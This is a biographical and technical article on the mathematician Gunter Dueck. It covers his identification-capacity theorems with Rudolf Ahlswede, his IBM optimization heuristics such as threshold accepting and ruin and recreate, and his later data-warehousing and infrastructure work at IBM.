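# Gunter Dueck: mathematician, IBM technologist and author

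## Information theory at Bielefeld, 1971 to 1987

Gunter Dueck (born 1951) is a German mathematician, technologist and author. He studied mathematics and business from 1971 to 1975, took his doctorate at Bielefeld University in 1977 and completed his Habilitation, the German qualification that traditionally entitles a scholar to a professorship, in 1981. He was then a professor of mathematics at Bielefeld for five years. In 1987 he moved to IBM's Scientific Center in Heidelberg, and he was chief technology officer of IBM Germany when he left the company in August 2011. He has since worked as a freelance writer and speaker. His main contribution to information theory is the theory of identification, which he and his doctoral supervisor Rudolf Ahlswede worked out at Bielefeld in 1986 and published in 1989.

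Most of these dates come from two CVs on Dueck's website, Omnisophie, both entitled *Vita Gunter Dueck*: one in German (2024) and a shorter one in English (2018). Other sources support much of the outline. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Gunter Dueck* entry lists his doctorate, its year and his supervisor. *Gunter Duecks Wild Duck* (Janßen 2001), a book review for the German mathematicians' association, gives the same dates for his Habilitation, professorship and move to IBM, though the reviewer may well have taken them from Dueck. EconBiz's *Gunter Dueck* page, which draws on German National Library data, gives his year of birth and the date he began freelancing, 1 September 2011, which fits his leaving IBM in August. The London Speaker Bureau's biography does not independently confirm the CTO title, because it follows the English CV almost word for word.

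### Göttingen, then Bielefeld

Dueck's CVs do not specify where he studied before his doctorate, but it was probably Göttingen for at least part of the time. In a memoir in Ahlswede's posthumous lecture volume *Identification and Other Probabilistic Models* (2021), Dueck describes himself as a statistics student at the University of Göttingen around 1974 who visited the statistics institute nearly every day. He does not mention where he began in 1971 or where he took the business courses. He did not come to Bielefeld until 1976.

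Ahlswede (1938–2010) was a guest professor at the Göttingen institute when he met Dueck. He lectured on information theory and, in the manner of the mathematician Paul Erdős, offered a reward for solving an open problem, in this case 100 German marks and a doctorate. Dueck, who had asked to write up the lectures, thought he had a proof. Ahlswede found a gap in it, and an hour later he found the theorem needed to close it in a paper that the combinatorialist Gyula Katona was just finishing. Dueck received 50 marks and his first joint paper, but not the doctorate.

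In 1976 Bielefeld, then a new university, made Ahlswede a full professor, and Dueck went with him as his assistant. Ahlswede gave his assistants one-year contracts and warned Dueck that there might never be a chair in information theory for him. Dueck finished his thesis, on bounds for error probabilities in channel coding, in 15 months.

The Habilitation came out of a problem that Ahlswede had been unable to solve for ten years, the strong converse for the multiple-access channel, in which many senders share one receiver. (A converse is a proof that no code can beat a stated limit. A strong converse shows that the limit holds even when users tolerate a fixed rate of errors.) In 1980 Ahlswede wrote a complete paper on it, but noticed a mistake while typing the last line. Dueck then had the idea for a proof in the shower one Saturday and brought in ten lines on Monday. By Dueck's account,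 Ahlswede slammed his office door, stayed away until Friday, and came back, still upset, to tell him to start his Habilitation with it. Dueck wrote this down decades later and it reads like a story he had told often, but the dates agree with the CV.

Dueck then had a five-year contract as professor. No post in or near information theory came up during those years, much as Ahlswede had warned, and Dueck went to IBM when the contract ran out.

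### What a noisy channel can carry

Information theorists describe a noisy communication link as a channel: a table W(y|x) with the probability of each output y for each input x. Take a binary channel that flips each bit with probability 10%, independently of all the other bits. (A channel with this independence is "memoryless".)

In the classical problem, which Claude Shannon posed in 1948, the sender has M possible messages. Sender and receiver agree on a codeword of n symbols for each message, and on a decoding set, meaning the received words that the receiver will read as that message. The decoding sets must not overlap, since the receiver has to settle on a single message. Shannon showed that M can grow like 2^(nC) while the chance of error stays as small as one likes. The number C is the transmission capacity of the channel, in bits per use, and reliable codes cannot exceed it. For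 the binary channel with flip probability p,

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

H measures the randomness of the noise. At an error rate of 10%, H is 0.469, so C is 0.531, and a thousand uses of the channel can carry about 531 bits.

### A different question for the receiver

In 1986 Ahlswede came into Dueck's office with a preprint by Joseph JáJá of the University of Maryland, "Identification is easier than decoding". JáJá's receiver has one particular message in mind and needs to determine only whether the sender chose it, not which message was sent. Dueck's example is a crowded Hungarian border post in 1980, where an official called out names over a terrible loudspeaker. A traveller only had to decide whether each name was his, without making out the others. The editors of Ahlswede's lectures use the example of a car key, where each car in range has to detect only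 whether the signal is meant to open it, not which car the signal is for.

If the sender knew which message the receiver cared about, one bit would be enough. The sender doesn't know this, so the signal has to work for every question the receiver might have.

JáJá had already shown that identification is easier than transmission. On the binary channel with 10% errors, the identification rate is 1 bit per use, compared with 0.531 for transmission. Nearly all 2^n words of length n can serve as codewords, because long words that differ in even a small share of their places are easy to tell apart in a direct comparison. The number of messages still grows exponentially with n, as it does in transmission, where it is about 2^(0.531n). *Deterministic identification over channels with finite output* (Colomer, Deppe and colleagues, 2024) gives the identification rate for any memoryless channel with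 finite alphabets as the logarithm of the number of distinct rows in the table W. This holds as long as the sender uses one fixed codeword per message.

In *Identification via channels*, Ahlswede and Dueck (1989) let the sender make random choices. An example from elementary number theory, which is not the construction in their paper, shows how this helps. Suppose the sender holds a million-bit message, and the receiver wants to check whether it equals his own million-bit message. Both read their messages as whole numbers. The sender picks a prime at random from the first 100 million primes, divides his message by it, and sends the prime and the remainder. The hundred-millionth prime is a little over 2 billion, so the prime and the remainder each fit into 31 bits, or 62 bits in all. The receiver divides his own message by the same prime and compares remainders.

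If the messages are equal, the remainders always match. If they differ, the remainders match only when the prime divides the difference. That difference is below 2^1,000,000, so it has fewer than a million distinct prime factors, and at most a million of the 100 million primes can give matching remainders. A wrong message therefore passes at most 1% of the time. The true figure is below 0.1%, since nearly all primes are much larger than 2. On the channel with 10% errors, sending 62 bits takes about 117 uses at capacity, while sending the whole message would take nearly 1.9 million.

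This differs from an ordinary checksum, which is fixed for each message. There are far more million-bit messages than 62-bit checksums, so some pairs of messages share a fixed checksum, and for those pairs the receiver is always wrong. Ahlswede remarks in the lectures that ordinary checksums are fine if only the error averaged over all pairs matters. The 1989 theorem covers the worst pair, for which the sender needs randomness.

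### The 1989 theorem

In the general setting, each of N messages has a probability distribution over input words, from which the sender draws at random, and a decoding set of received words that count as a "yes" for that message. An error of the first kind occurs when the sender sends the message the receiver is checking for, but noise pushes the output outside the decoding set and the receiver answers "no". An error of the second kind occurs when the sender sends a different message, but the output still lands in the receiver's decoding set. An identification code must keep the probability of the first error small for every message and that of the second small for every pair of messages.

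Shannon's rule that decoding sets must not overlap has disappeared, and most of the gain comes from that. A received word can be a "yes" for a huge number of messages at once, provided that any two messages differ on most of their words. The construction goes like this:

1. Take a good transmission code for the channel, with M codewords, where M is about 2^(nC).
2. Assign to each identification message a subset of these codewords. All the subsets have the same size, a small fraction ε of M, and any two of them share at most a fraction λ of their members.
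3. To send a message, draw a codeword at random from its subset and transmit it.
4. The receiver decodes the codeword in the ordinary way, then checks whether it belongs to the subset of the message he cares about.

An error of the first kind now occurs only if the underlying transmission code fails. An error of the second kind occurs only if that code fails or the element drawn lies in the overlap of two subsets, which happens with probability at most λ.

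Such subsets can be counted by picking one, discarding every subset that overlaps it too much, and repeating the process with those that remain. Ahlswede and Dueck showed that each pick eliminates so small a share that at least 2^(εM)/M picks are possible. Since M is about 2^(nC), where C is Shannon's capacity, the number of identifiable messages grows doubly exponentially, like 2^(2^(nC)).

The counting argument works when λ · log₂(1/ε − 1) is greater than 2. For λ = 1%, this requires ε to be below 2^(−200), which lowers the upper exponent by 200 whatever the length of the code. A thousand uses of the 10% channel then give roughly 2^(2^331) messages instead of 2^(2^531), ignoring the losses that real transmission codes of this length suffer. At 100,000 uses, the reduction is less than half a percent of the upper exponent.

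The theorem shows that the number of bits needed to check a message grows with the logarithm of the message's length. This does not break Shannon's limit, because the receiver learns only a yes or no, not the message itself. A list of 2^(2^331) messages is far beyond any practical need, and writing down just one of them would take around 2^331 bits. The prime-number scheme has the same logarithmic growth, but it uses half its bits to name the prime, so on a noiseless binary channel it reaches only 2^(2^(n/2)) messages, while the subsets reach the full exponent.

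Dueck has described the discovery twice, in the memoir and in his book *Omnisophie*. In the book, Ahlswede was the first to suspect a double exponential, and Dueck guessed the exact form 2^(2^(nC)) the next morning because it matched Shannon's law neatly. In the memoir, the two men were sure of the answer and how to prove it after two or three days. Completing the proof then took months.

### The half that was missing

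The construction shows that a double exponential with exponent C is possible. Proving that nothing larger is possible requires a converse. This is easy on a noiseless binary channel, because different messages need different decoding sets, each decoding set is a subset of the 2^n possible outputs, and there are only 2^(2^n) subsets. Noise makes the proof much harder. Ahlswede and Dueck proved the limit only for codes whose two error probabilities shrink exponentially as n grows, and they called this a "soft" converse. Their proof did not rule out that a code with a steady 1% error rate could do better.

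Ahlswede and Dueck had wanted a neater argument. Ahlswede explains in the lectures that they planned to take any identification code and replace its random draws from very large sets of input words with draws from sets of about 2^(nC) words, without much change at the receiver's end. They could then have counted the small sets, but they could not make the plan work.

Te Sun Han and Sergio Verdú proved the strong converse in 1992 by a route close to that plan. Brüche, Mross and colleagues trace the argument and its later refinements in *Converse Techniques for Identification via Channels* (2024). For any distribution the sender draws from, there is a list of somewhat more than 2^(nC) input words (repeats allowed) such that a uniform draw from the list produces almost the same distribution of outputs. The number of such lists is doubly exponential, with an exponent close to C. If a code has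 more messages than there are lists, two of its messages must share a list. The receiver then sees nearly the same outputs for both and cannot keep both kinds of error small. The result holds whenever the two permitted error rates add up to less than 1. Otherwise the problem is trivial, since a receiver can ignore the channel and toss a suitably weighted coin.

Ahlswede later returned to the original plan and completed it with a combinatorial proof, which showed that the idea was sound. The 1989 paper had lacked the tool for it. The theorem as usually stated today, with fixed error rates, is the work of four people rather than two.

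### Feedback

The second paper appeared in the same journal issue, directly behind the first. Suppose the sender sees at once, and without error, what the receiver has received. Shannon had shown in 1956 that such feedback does not raise the transmission capacity of a memoryless channel at all. Ahlswede and Dueck (1989), in *Identification in the presence of feedback*, proved that it does raise the identification capacity, and they found formulas of an unfamiliar kind. For a channel that is noisy but not useless (C greater than zero), the identification capacity with feedback is

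- the largest value of H(W(·|x)) over the input symbols x, if the sender may not randomize;
- the largest possible entropy of the channel's output, over all ways of choosing the inputs at random, if he may.

The formulas give these values for the binary channel with 10% errors. A transmission rate R means 2^(nR) messages, and an identification rate R means 2^(2^(nR)) messages.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
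|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Identification, fixed codewords | 0 | 0.469 |
| Identification, randomized sender | 0.531 | 1 |

The 0.469 is H(0.1), the randomness of the noise, which the sender and receiver can now put to use. If the sender transmits the same symbol n times, the receiver gets a string with random flips in it, and the feedback shows the sender exactly which symbols were flipped. The two now share a random string, which they can use the way the earlier example used the prime. For each message, they have agreed beforehand on a rule that turns any such string into a short label. The sender transmits the label of his message in comparatively few further uses of the channel, and the receiver compares it with the label of the message he has in mind. Winter, in *Identification via Quantum Channels in the Presence of Prior Correlation and Feedback*, credits the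 underlying hashing idea to Ahlswede and Dueck and says that one shared random bit per use, plus negligible communication, gives an identification capacity of 1.

A sender who may randomize does even better, because he can vary the symbols and add his own randomness to that of the noise. On this channel, his randomness contributes 0.531 and the noise contributes 0.469, for a total of exactly 1.

Without randomization at the sender, a perfect channel with feedback has an identification capacity of zero on the double-exponential scale, because it creates no shared randomness. At an error rate of 49%, the transmission capacity is only about 0.0003 bits per use, but the identification capacity with feedback is above 0.999. At exactly 50%, the identification capacity drops to zero because even the short label can no longer be transmitted. These figures are limits for very long codes, and at a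 49% error rate the "comparatively few further uses" would be a very large number in practice.

### The prize and later work

Both papers came out in January 1989 in the *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, with Bielefeld as the authors' affiliation, although Dueck had by then been at IBM for more than a year. The first won the Information Theory Society Paper Award of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The society confirms the award on its page for the paper but gives no year. The year 1990 comes from Dueck, who remembers the letter arriving a few days before Christmas. It is plausible, as the award's rules require a paper from the preceding four calendar years. Ahlswede had won the same prize two years earlier for work with Imre Csiszár.

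Around that time a new university was looking for a professor of information theory. No such post had existed when Dueck needed one. Someone at the university called him, but he declined to apply. Ten years later he learned that Ahlswede had been pushing for the chair in order to bring him back.

Research on the theory continues, and much of the recent work addresses its most awkward assumption, that the sender randomizes. For the number of identifiable messages to grow double exponentially, an encoder has to handle bit strings of exponential length, which is infeasible for very simple transmitters such as those in molecular communication. Colomer and colleagues therefore study senders with fixed codewords on channels with a continuous range of inputs. For codewords of length n, the number of identifiable messages then grows like 2^(R·n·log n), faster than in transmission but far slower than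 a double exponential. For a channel whose input is the probability of receiving a 1, they place the rate R between 1/4 and 1/2. In a companion study, *Zero-entropy encoders and simultaneous decoders in identification via quantum channels*, Colomer, Deppe and colleagues (2024) found that a sender restricted to pure quantum states, which involve no random mixing, can still achieve double-exponential growth.

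German federal funding for 6G mobile networks and "post-Shannon" communication supports part of this research. Most of the applications are proposals, such as a factory controller that checks whether any sensor reports a critical state, or a car that checks whether its neighbour has announced a particular manoeuvre. A more concrete scheme, described in Ahlswede's volume, lets a tag reader call up a single contactless tag by sending a random position and the value there of a polynomial that belongs to the tag. The right tag recognizes the call, but an eavesdropper cannot easily follow it. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few positions, so false answers are rare, as they were with the prime factors above.

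It is harder to judge how far the theory has spread beyond Ahlswede's own circle. Christian Deppe and Andreas Winter co-wrote both of the 2024 studies by Colomer and colleagues. In 2011 they and Dueck were among the eight organizers of Bielefeld University's *Symposium in Remembrance of Rudolf Ahlswede*, held a month before Dueck left IBM.

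## Optimization research at IBM's Heidelberg Scientific Center

At Bielefeld, Dueck had proved theorems about what codes can achieve in the limit. After joining IBM's Scientific Center in Heidelberg in 1987, he turned to methods for finding good routes, schedules and networks in a reasonable amount of computer time. IBM ran scientific centers in several countries, where research groups worked with selected universities on projects related to customers' needs. According to the German CV on Omnisophie, Dueck founded a large working group in Heidelberg for industrial optimization problems, and according to the English version, he also managed a growing business in the field.

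### Why local search gets stuck

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of places. With 442 places there are about 10^976 possible round trips, so no computer can compare them all. Exact methods avoid listing every trip, but for a long time they could not solve problems of this size. Dueck (2006), in *Das Sintflutprinzip*, notes that Manfred Padberg and Giovanni Rinaldi found the best tour of 532 American cities only in 1987. A haulier usually needs a good answer by the next morning and can use heuristics, which are search methods that find good solutions quickly but do not guarantee the best one.

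The simplest method is local search. The program starts with any tour, makes a small random change, and keeps the new tour if it is shorter. A common change is to cut two links and rejoin the two pieces the other way round. A tour of 442 places allows about 97,000 such changes, and the search stops when none of them shortens the tour. The tour may still be poor, because improving it might take two changes, the first of which makes it longer.

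In *On the Convergence of "Threshold Accepting"*, Althöfer and Koschnick (1991) give a small example. Five solutions stand in a row, with values 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1, where lower is better, and the search can move only to a direct neighbour. Local search gets stuck at the solutions with values 2 and 1 because all their neighbours are worse. From a random start, it finds the best solution only 30% of the time.

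### Threshold accepting

The remedy that Dueck and Scheuer (1990), in *Threshold accepting*, proposed is to let the search go uphill, but only by a limited amount at each step:

1. Start with any solution and a threshold T above zero.
2. Make a small random change.
3. Accept the new solution if its cost is at most T higher than the current cost. Otherwise keep the current solution.
4. Repeat many times, lowering T bit by bit to zero.

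By the end T is zero, and the method is a local search again (except that it also accepts ties).

The established method at the time was simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi had introduced in the early 1980s. It also accepts every improvement, but it decides about worse solutions by chance. If the cost rises by Δ, it accepts with probability exp(−Δ/c), where c is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Take a tour of length 100, with threshold and temperature both at 5. Threshold accepting always takes a tour of 103 and never one of 107. Annealing takes the first with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.25. Threshold accepting therefore needs neither the exponential function nor a random number for its decision. (The summary of *Threshold accepting* (1990) on the mathematical database MaRDI has the method accepting every solution that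 is "much worse" than the old one. A "not" is missing.)

Dueck and Scheuer tested the method on travelling salesman problems and on the construction of error-correcting codes, where the task is to find many words that all differ from one another in many places. The best-known test problem was a set of 442 points that the mathematician Martin Grötschel had published. Threshold accepting found tours very close to the optimum in three or four minutes of computing time, and it also produced good codes. Even versions that tried the possible changes in a fixed order, with no random choices, gave very good results.

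### Was it really better than annealing?

The paper's subtitle describes the method as "appearing superior to simulated annealing". The inventors' own tests support that claim for two kinds of problem but do not show that the method is superior in general.

Althöfer and Koschnick, who worked at Dueck's old faculty in Bielefeld, studied the theory almost at once. Their main idea is that annealing is threshold accepting with a random threshold. Suppose the program draws the threshold T at random before every step, so that T is at least t with probability exp(−t/c), where c is the temperature. At temperature 5, T is then at least 3 with probability 0.55, so the program accepts the tour of 103 as often as annealing does. The same holds for every other tour. An annealing run is therefore a threshold accepting run with a random sequence of thresholds, and its chance of ending at the optimum is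 the average over all those sequences. At least one sequence must do as well as the average. So for any problem and any annealing schedule, there is a threshold schedule of the same length that is at least as likely to end at the best solution.

The proof gives no way of finding the schedule. Althöfer and Koschnick say that the result will have no direct impact on practice, and that most of the theory of annealing is no more useful. The good schedule may also look nothing like the one Dueck and Scheuer used, whose thresholds never rose. In the row of five solutions, a threshold that only falls leaves the search on the wrong side, at cost 4 or 1, in at least a quarter of long runs. Althöfer and Koschnick found the best 24-step schedule by trying all the possibilities on a computer. It raises the threshold to 3 twice, and the search ends at the optimum with probability 0.83.

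Annealing also keeps one theoretical advantage over threshold accepting. On problems such as this one, it converges to the best solution if its temperature falls slowly enough. Threshold accepting cannot, because it repeatedly needs a threshold of 3 to escape from the solution with cost 1, and at that threshold the search also has to leave the best solution. No single finite schedule works for every problem either. For any schedule, one can take three solutions in a row with costs 0, 2δ and δ, and choose δ so small that every positive threshold allows all moves. The search then treats the two ends alike, so it finishes at the best solution at most half the time.

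This matters less in practice, because a program can remember the best solution it has visited. The theory does make clear that the choice of schedule matters at least as much as the choice between the two rules. Later researchers developed other schedules. Siedentopf (1995), in *The Threshold Waving Algorithm for Job Shop Scheduling*, let the threshold rise and fall to sequence jobs on machines. *Old Bachelor Acceptance*, a method designed for a fixed time limit, has a threshold that adjusts itself and can become negative, in which case the search rejects small improvements. It includes Dueck and Scheuer's method as a special case.

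Simulated annealing remained more widely used than threshold accepting, the method in Dueck and Scheuer's 1990 paper. *A comparative study of both standard and adaptive versions of threshold accepting* (1995) compared the two methods on three scheduling problems and introduced threshold accepting as the "less frequently mentioned" one. It is safer to claim only that Dueck and Scheuer's rule is simpler than annealing and works well.

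### Water and records

In 1993 Dueck published two further rules in one paper. Both drop the comparison with the current solution.

The great deluge algorithm represents good solutions as high ground. As rain raises the water level, the search may move anywhere that is still above water. For tours, where shorter is better, the water level becomes a maximum length that the program gradually lowers. Record-to-record travel accepts any solution that is not much worse than the record, the best solution found so far. *Deterministic Annealing*, a page by the NEO research group in Málaga, sets this margin as a factor slightly above 1. The page defines the method by comparison with the record, but its printed formula uses the current solution instead.

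Suppose the current tour has length 100 and the shortest so far had length 98.

| Rule | Setting | Tour of 103 | Tour of 105 | Tour of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | temperature 5 | 55% | 37% | 25% |
| Threshold accepting | threshold 5 | accept | accept | reject |
| Great deluge | maximum length 108 | accept | accept | accept |
| Record-to-record travel | margin 5 | accept | reject | reject |

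Over several steps, threshold accepting can let the length rise from 100 to 105, then to 110 and 115, since each increase is within the threshold. The two later rules cap the length regardless of the current solution.

Dueck liked the image of the flood enough to write a novel around it, *Das Sintflutprinzip* ("The Deluge Principle"), most of which he wrote between 1994 and 1996. A publisher showed interest but then wanted a more sensible book, and the manuscript stayed on floppy disks until Springer published it in 2004. By then Dueck had found readers for this kind of writing through other books, including *Wild Duck*, which applies optimization ideas to people. The novel alternates between a story about a small people fleeing a flood and chapters on optimization that contain almost no formulas. Early on, two men quarrel over who is taller, and the village judge has them tied up in an empty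 cistern and slowly fills it with water.

The factual chapters draw on Dueck's work with IBM's customers. He used to tell them, correctly, that his solutions were provably close to the optimum. They were astonished that he could not deliver the optimum, and showed him a small firm's brochure that promised it. In the end he gave up and called his own solutions optimal. He also found that the people involved seldom really wanted to cut costs. They wanted interesting work, pleasant colleagues and some peace and security, and these wishes could stand in the way of an optimized delivery plan.

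### Ruin and recreate

The group's mathematical methods also fell short on some of the customers' problems. In *Optimization with ruin recreate*, an IBM patent, Dueck, Maehler and colleagues (2002) report that annealing and threshold accepting gave unsatisfactory results or failed outright when the group tried to design communication networks. The group also had trouble with steel mill schedules, airline schedules and very complex tour planning.

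Both methods rely on small changes having small effects. But in a network, moving one connection can change the cost drastically, and in a tight schedule, almost any small change breaks some rule, such as a delivery time. Programmers often get around this by allowing violations and penalizing them, but the search can then settle on a plan that still breaks a rule slightly and may be useless.

The group's answer was to make large changes. Schrimpf, Schneider and colleagues (2000), in *Record breaking optimization results using the ruin and recreate principle*, with Dueck as the fourth author, describe solutions that the program partly but significantly ruins and then rebuilds. For delivery vehicles, the patent gives the details:

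1. Start with a legal plan.
2. Remove a batch of customers. They may be neighbours on the map, a random selection, or a stretch of one vehicle's route.
3. Put them back one at a time, in random order, each at the cheapest place in any route that breaks no rule. If no vehicle can take a customer, add a vehicle.
4. Decide whether to keep the new plan, for example by threshold accepting, and repeat.

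Every intermediate plan is legal, so the user can stop the program at any time and send the vehicles out. Dueck and colleagues considered this so valuable in practice that they would have accepted somewhat longer routes for it.

The researchers tested the method on 56 standard problems, each with 100 customers who accept deliveries only at certain times. The aim was first to use as few vehicles as possible and then to keep the distance short. Compared with the best earlier results of Yves Rochat and Éric Taillard, the method did better on 31 problems, equally well on 24 and worse on one. Compared with work before Rochat and Taillard, it did better on 36, equally well on 12 and worse on 8. The first comparison is fairer because both groups used unrounded distances, while some of the older studies had truncated distances to one decimal place. A run took about half an hour on a 233 MHz workstation.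 All the runs used threshold accepting, the rule from 1990, for step 4 of the newer method.

Much of the method's strength comes from the rebuilding step. On the 442-point problem, where the shortest tour has length 50,783.5, a random tour is about 15 times too long. A tour built from scratch by cheapest insertion is on average only 14.5% too long, so the search starts near the optimal length. But the removal step has to suit the rebuilding step. Removing a run of consecutive places leaves one long link across the gap, and cheapest insertion often puts the places elsewhere and leaves that link in place.

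For networks, the program removes a few of the required connections and routes them again as cheaply as it can. The patent's small example has six offices. A network that gives every connection a backup route has total length 1,048 if one designs the basic network first and adds the backups afterwards. Designing both together brings it down to 861, a saving of 18%. (The patent's figure of 21.7% takes the shorter network as the base.)

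A larger example starts from a case described in the patent as real-life, in which 15 sites all communicate with one computing centre, as the branches of a bank or insurer do. Customers often asked IBM how much they would save by running their networks jointly. To find out, the group combined three copies of the 15-site network, shifted on the map, and obtained a joint network that cost 26.3% less than three separate ones. This is good evidence that IBM sold optimization as a service, and of what its customers wanted to know. But Dueck and colleagues name no customers, and the saving comes from a constructed case, so it does not show what any company gained.

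### Where the methods are used now

All of these methods have found users outside IBM, at least in research. Later studies that cite the 1990 paper apply or discuss threshold accepting in vehicle routing, factory scheduling, production planning and fitting economic models, and one describes a computerized system for urban refuse collection. Several works that cite the 1993 paper, *New optimization heuristics. The great deluge algorithm and the record-to-record travel*, deal with university exam timetables, and one of them uses a variant called "flex-deluge".

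Ruin and recreate is still an active line of research in vehicle routing. *A Fresh Ruin & Recreate Implementation for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* reports that exact methods can solve some problems with up to 360 customers, but their computing times severely limit their use in logistics, which leaves plenty of room for heuristics. The paper also criticizes researchers for adding so many ways to ruin and recreate that others can hardly reproduce the results. Its own version returns to a single way of ruining a plan.

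## From data warehousing to chief technology officer, to 2011

Dueck's optimization group in Heidelberg had worked out better plans for IBM's customers. In his next job, he helped customers learn from the records they already had. Janßen, then head of IT at the reinsurer Munich Re, describes the work as drawing conclusions from immense collections of data about what a company's customers want and how they behave. The date of the change is uncertain, but Janßen treats the data work as well established in his notice from early 2001, so it probably began in the 1990s.

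### Data warehouses and data mining

A large insurer might have separate computer systems for car policies, household policies and claims. Each serves its own department well enough, but nobody can easily find out how many customers hold both policies and have never made a claim, because the systems store names and addresses in different ways.

A data warehouse is a central database that gathers a company's records so that analysts can study them together. Programs copy new records from each system at regular intervals, convert them to a common format and match entries that belong to the same person. *Höherer Nutzwert von Daten durch Business Intelligence*, an IBM sales paper, describes the goal as a "single version of the truth", meaning that all departments share one view of the data and get consistent answers however they phrase a query. Many companies fell short of this. In *Data Warehouses*,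 Burger (2009) quotes the IBM specialist Bill O'Connell, who thought that much of what people called a data warehouse was really a data mart (a smaller collection, usually for one department) or something else.

The travel company TUI Germany had the typical problem of many different systems, thousands of staff and partners, and millions of customers. Its head of business intelligence says in IBM's *TUI Case Study* that the company would be "blind" without its data warehouse. The case study is advertising, and nothing connects Dueck with TUI, but it shows what IBM was selling.

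Data mining is the search for patterns in such records, including ones nobody thought to look for. Suppose a telephone company has a million customers and loses 2% of them each year. Its analysts might find a group of 50,000 customers who leave at a rate of 10%, perhaps because their tariff no longer suits the calls they make. A special offer to that group would go to only 5% of all customers but reach a quarter of the 20,000 who would otherwise leave. Uwe Hoehne, a consultant at IBM, recalled similar work with airlines that were moving from state to private ownership. They wanted to know who their loyal customers were and how to keep them at a reasonable cost.

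Dueck's two CVs differ on his part in this business. According to the English one on Omnisophie, he "founded" the Business Intelligence Services, covering data warehouses and data mining, for IBM Central Europe. According to the German one, he played a major part in building up the data warehouse services of IBM Germany. Both can be true if the business began in Germany and spread, but the German wording is safer because it claims less. Other people certainly had a large share in the work. The IT History Society has an entry on another engineer from IBM's Heidelberg center, who developed many of the key technical components for what became "a huge services business". European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Gunter Dueck*, a speaker biography, also includes the founding claim, but it copies the English CV almost word for word.

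Dueck did not find it easy at first to start something new inside a large company. In *The art of innovation*, an interview with the Swiss magazine MQ, he spoke of "apprenticeship years" at IBM and thought some training in how to be an entrepreneur within a company would have shortened them.

### Distinguished Engineer

By early 2001 Dueck was an IBM Distinguished Engineer, a senior rank on the company's technical career path, which lets specialists rise without becoming line managers. According to Janßen, Distinguished Engineers report directly to top management, are responsible for the company's technological direction and lead its community of specialists.

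Janßen also calls the rank the top of the technical path, which is not quite right because IBM Fellows are above it. IBM made only its top 50 technical experts Fellows, according to *Pat Selinger*, the Computer History Museum's biography of a database researcher who became one in 1994. Dueck's CVs do not list the title of Fellow.

He was also a member of the IBM Academy of Technology for many years, an internal society of leading engineers and scientists who study technical questions and advise the company's executives.

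The CVs also list work on IBM's strategy and on "cultural change", but no specific projects. Dueck gave his view of the cultural problem in a 2010 podcast, which IBM published in English as *Dynamic infrastructure solutions for an intelligent world*. He said that salespeople worked for money, technical staff for renown and managers for targets, and that they quarrelled because they did not realize they were dealing with different cultures.

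### Wild ducks

IBM had long called employees who did not fit in "wild ducks". Thomas J. Watson Jr., its chief executive from 1956 to 1971, took the name from a story by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, which Watson (1963) retold in *A Business and Its Beliefs*. In the story, a man on the coast of Zealand liked to watch the wild ducks fly south each autumn. Out of kindness he began to put out food on a pond, and some stayed for the winter. After three or four years they were so fat and lazy that they could hardly fly. Kierkegaard's moral was that one can tame a wild duck but never make a tame duck wild again. Watson added that every business needs its wild ducks, and that IBM tried not to tame them.

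The idea was older than the book. IBM's *Quintessential Quotes*, a selection from the company's archives, includes a 1958 remark in which Watson urged people who were "a little bit wild" to stay that way and not let anyone turn them into "the safe company man". He had practical reasons to worry about this, as the number of employees more than tripled to 270,000 while he was in charge, according to IBM's *Thomas J. Watson Jr*.

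In Janßen's version of the story, the ducks live in Copenhagen, where visitors to the park feed them, until one hard winter the food stops and the ducks starve because they have forgotten how to fly south. This is a more dramatic warning than Watson's version, in which the ducks only get fat. Janßen also reports a later version of the company's motto, that IBM tolerates wild ducks as long as they fly in formation. He presents it as a change in company philosophy, but it sounds more like a joke employees told about their managers.

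An interviewer for the start-up platform CODE_n wrote that Dueck earned the nickname "Wild Duck", which echoes his surname, during his years at IBM. Schlangenotto (2020), in a speaker agency's profile titled *Prof. Dr. Gunter Dueck*, traces it to his reputation as a lateral thinker. It is unclear who first used it. Dueck had used it as a book title by 2000, and in 2007 he published a piece in the computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum* titled *Entrepreneuring & Wild Dueck*, with "Dueck" spelled like his surname.

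Dueck said in the IBM podcast that he had perhaps often gone too far in earlier years. He thought colleagues had come to trust him more over time, as they saw that he identified the right trends. Soon after he left IBM, he also defended it. When CODE_n's interviewer asked whether the company had learned anything from Apple, he answered that it understood its large corporate customers very well, and that its critics failed to see how hard it is for one company to be everything to everyone.

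### Dynamic infrastructure

In early 2009 IBM announced a strategy called "dynamic infrastructure" at a trade event in Las Vegas, using the term for data centres that are standardized, shared and largely automated. Silicon UK's *IBM pushes for 21st century infrastructure* reported that the company also appointed Erich Clementi to manage its cloud computing services. Dueck led the German side of the new business in 2009 and 2010, and explained the subject to German computer scientists in his article *Dynamische Infrastrukturen* (2009).

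According to his German CV, Dueck had a leading role in building a new growth field for the whole IBM Corporation. In the IBM podcast, he described a more modest effort by a small, hand-picked team to shape the new business area at IBM Germany.

They wanted to reduce waste. Dueck said that many servers ran at only 15% of their capacity and that companies had accumulated different types of machine that did not work together properly. *Wissen, wohin die Reise geht* (2010), an IBM brochure that he signed in January of that year, gives a similar figure from the research firm Gartner, which said that data centres without virtualization left "up to" 85% of their computing capacity unused. So 15% was the low end of the range, not the average.

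Servers stood idle partly because companies often bought a separate machine for each program, so that one program's crash would not affect the others, and sized each machine for the program's busiest hour. Virtualization removes the need for separate machines by using software to divide one physical server into several virtual ones. These share the processor and memory, but each has its own operating system, so a program runs as if it had a computer to itself.

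Ten equal servers, each at 15% load, together do the work of one and a half fully loaded machines, so two servers at 75% can carry the same load and the company can switch off the other eight. The saving depends on the programs being busy at different hours. If three of the ten double their load at once, the total rises from 150% to 195% of one machine, and the two servers are nearly full. If all ten double together, the total is 300% and the company needs at least three servers, with nothing in reserve. Careful planners therefore keep some spare capacity, but even four servers instead of ten is a large saving. Fewer machines also need less electricity and cooling, which according to the brochure made up as much as 44% of a data centre's running costs.

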